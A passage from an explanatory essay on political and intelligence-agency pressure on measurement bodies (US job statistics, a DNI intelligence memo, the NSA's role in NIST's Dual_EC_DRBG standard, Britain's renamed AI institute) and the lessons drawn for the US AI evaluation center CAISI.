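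Two differences make CAISI's position worse. Dorian missed Alabama, which showed within days that the Birmingham office was right, but nothing comparable will settle whether a model's answer about Taiwan was "misleading". The Birmingham office had also published its statement before the pressure began, whereas CAISI has no local offices that can speak to the public before headquarters does. The rules led to a finding of misconduct, but it came nine months later and had little effect on Jacobs's career. Trump nominated him to lead NOAA again in 2025, and the Senate confirmed him.

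### The jobs figures

On August 1, 2025, the Bureau of Labor Statistics reported that US employers had added only 73,000 jobs in July. It also cut its earlier estimates for May and June by a combined 258,000. Revisions are routine, because some employers answer the bureau's survey late, but these were unusually large. Within hours Trump announced he was firing the commissioner, Erika McEntarfer, and claimed without evidence that the figures were "rigged".

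William Beach, who held the job in Trump's first term, called the dismissal groundless. He said the commissioner doesn't calculate the numbers and sees them only after staff have finished. The bureau kept publishing unwelcome figures. Its next report showed 22,000 new jobs in August and revised June's small gain to a loss. A few days later, the bureau estimated that the economy had 911,000 fewer jobs in March 2025 than previously reported. Trump's first choice to replace McEntarfer, the economist E. J. Antoni, withdrew after criticism from economists of both parties.

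The firing was an attempt to put pressure on results by punishing the person responsible for them, though it did not change any known figure. It came two months before CAISI published its DeepSeek evaluation, and it showed that the administration was willing to publicly dismiss the head of a measurement agency over a finding. CAISI's director lacks the four-year term that McEntarfer had by law, and a bill that only writes the center into law would not stop a president from removing its head.

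The Bureau of Labor Statistics' resistance to political pressure would be harder to reproduce at CAISI. The bureau has a large career staff, detailed published methods and a fixed release calendar, and economists and investors depend on its jobs figures and know them well. If a jobs report were missing or strangely calculated, it would be news the same morning. CAISI has no release calendar, and its methods have changed from one report to the next for good technical reasons. If it dropped a benchmark because an official disliked the result, a reader could easily mistake the change for an improvement in the test.

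### The assessment of Tren de Aragua

In March 2025 Trump invoked the Alien Enemies Act, a 1798 law, to deport alleged members of the Venezuelan gang Tren de Aragua. The law applies to an invasion or incursion by a foreign nation or government, so Trump asserted in his proclamation that the gang was acting at the direction of Nicolás Maduro's government. US intelligence agencies had already concluded otherwise.

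The office of Tulsi Gabbard, the Director of National Intelligence, asked analysts at the National Intelligence Council to reconsider the matter. Joe Kent, her acting chief of staff, wrote in an email that some rewriting was needed "so this document is not used against the DNI or POTUS". The finished memorandum, dated April 7, still concluded that Maduro's government probably had no policy of cooperating with the gang and was not directing its operations in the United States. The FBI partly disagreed, believing that some Venezuelan officials had helped gang members migrate.

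The memorandum became public in early May, after the Freedom of the Press Foundation obtained it through a records request. Gabbard then dismissed the council's acting chair, Michael Collins, and his deputy. Her office accused them of politicizing intelligence. The New York Times published Kent's emails later that month.

Kent's stated reason makes this request an attempt to control the results, because whether a document can be used against the President has no bearing on whether it is true. Asking analysts to reconsider an assessment is otherwise ordinary supervision and can improve their work. The analysts kept their main conclusion, and two of their leaders lost their jobs.

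CAISI's benchmark scores are less exposed to this kind of request than an intelligence judgment, since an official would have to ask for a false number. But its reports also contain staff judgments, such as that Kimi K2 Thinking was "only a modest improvement" and that GLM-5.2 was "probably" the most capable open-weight model. An official could ask for different wording without asking anyone to lie. The public would learn of the request only if the official put it in writing, as Kent did, and someone released it. The proposal to create an AI evaluation center under the Director of National Intelligence would have put model testing in the same office.

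### The Dual_EC_DRBG standard

NIST's own worst experience of such pressure involved the National Security Agency (NSA), not a politician. In 2006 NIST published a standard for generating the random numbers computers use to make encryption keys. The NSA, which both protects American communications and breaks foreign ones, had promoted one of the standard's four methods, Dual_EC_DRBG. The law requires NIST to consult the NSA on such standards.

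The method uses two fixed points, P and Q, on an elliptic curve, a mathematical object whose points can be added together and multiplied by whole numbers. The generator keeps a secret number s. At each step it works as follows:

1. It computes the point s·Q and outputs most of that point's x-coordinate, leaving out 16 bits.
2. It computes s·P and uses that point's x-coordinate as the next secret number.

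Someone who knows a number d for which P = d·Q can use one output to predict everything the generator produces afterward. They first reconstruct s·Q from that output by trying the roughly 65,000 possible values of the missing bits. Multiplying s·Q by d gives d·s·Q, which equals s·P, and the x-coordinate of s·P is the next secret number. Calculating d from P and Q alone is practically impossible, but whoever chose the points could have picked d first.

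Two Microsoft researchers, Dan Shumow and Niels Ferguson, pointed this out in 2007, but NIST kept the method in the standard. Emails later made public show that a NIST cryptographer had asked in 2004 where Q came from. A colleague on the drafting project answered that the NSA had rejected a more open way of generating it and that he was not allowed to discuss this publicly. In September 2013 news organizations reported, from documents leaked by Edward Snowden, that the NSA had worked to weaken encryption standards. Within days, NIST advised against using the method, and it removed the method in a revision begun the following year. Nobody outside the NSA has shown that the agency kept a value of d.

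The NSA exerted its influence by controlling the method. NIST's staff seem to have acted in good faith, and computers that followed the standard worked as specified. In 2014, an outside review for NIST recommended that the agency hire more of its own cryptographers and be free to reject the NSA's advice.

The case is relevant to CAISI because it must develop tests with defense and intelligence agencies, which know more than it does about some threats and have interests of their own. Under the order of June 2026, the NSA also helps to build the classified process for measuring models' hacking abilities. The NSA's director decides when to share those assessments with developers and researchers, as Senator Budd's office noted. There is no sign that the NSA has distorted an AI test, but outsiders cannot examine a classified benchmark the way Shumow and Ferguson examined Dual_EC_DRBG. They could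 find the weakness in that algorithm because NIST had published it, and even then NIST took six years to act.

### Britain's renamed institute

In February 2025, almost four months before Lutnick announced CAISI, the British government renamed its AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute. Peter Kyle, the technology secretary, announced the change at the Munich Security Conference. The government said the institute would concentrate on serious risks with security implications, such as cyberattacks and help with chemical or biological weapons, and would not focus on bias or freedom of speech. It also said a new team would work with the Home Office on criminal uses of AI.

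Ministers who answer to Parliament openly controlled the institute's agenda here. Critics could say that bias in AI systems harms people too, and that dropping it so soon after Trump's inauguration looked like an attempt to please Washington. The government could answer that other bodies can study bias, while few can test whether a model can help with nerve agents. A month after Britain told its institute to leave bias alone, the American institute asked its partners to make "ideological bias" a priority.

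British ministers changed their institute's name and the subjects it studies but let it go on testing and reporting, and it still finds faults in the products of leading American companies. According to Transformer, OpenAI's documentation for GPT-5.6 and Anthropic's for Mythos and Fable list several vulnerabilities found by the British institute and none found by CAISI. Much of that difference is probably due to funding, since the British institute has more than three times as many staff.
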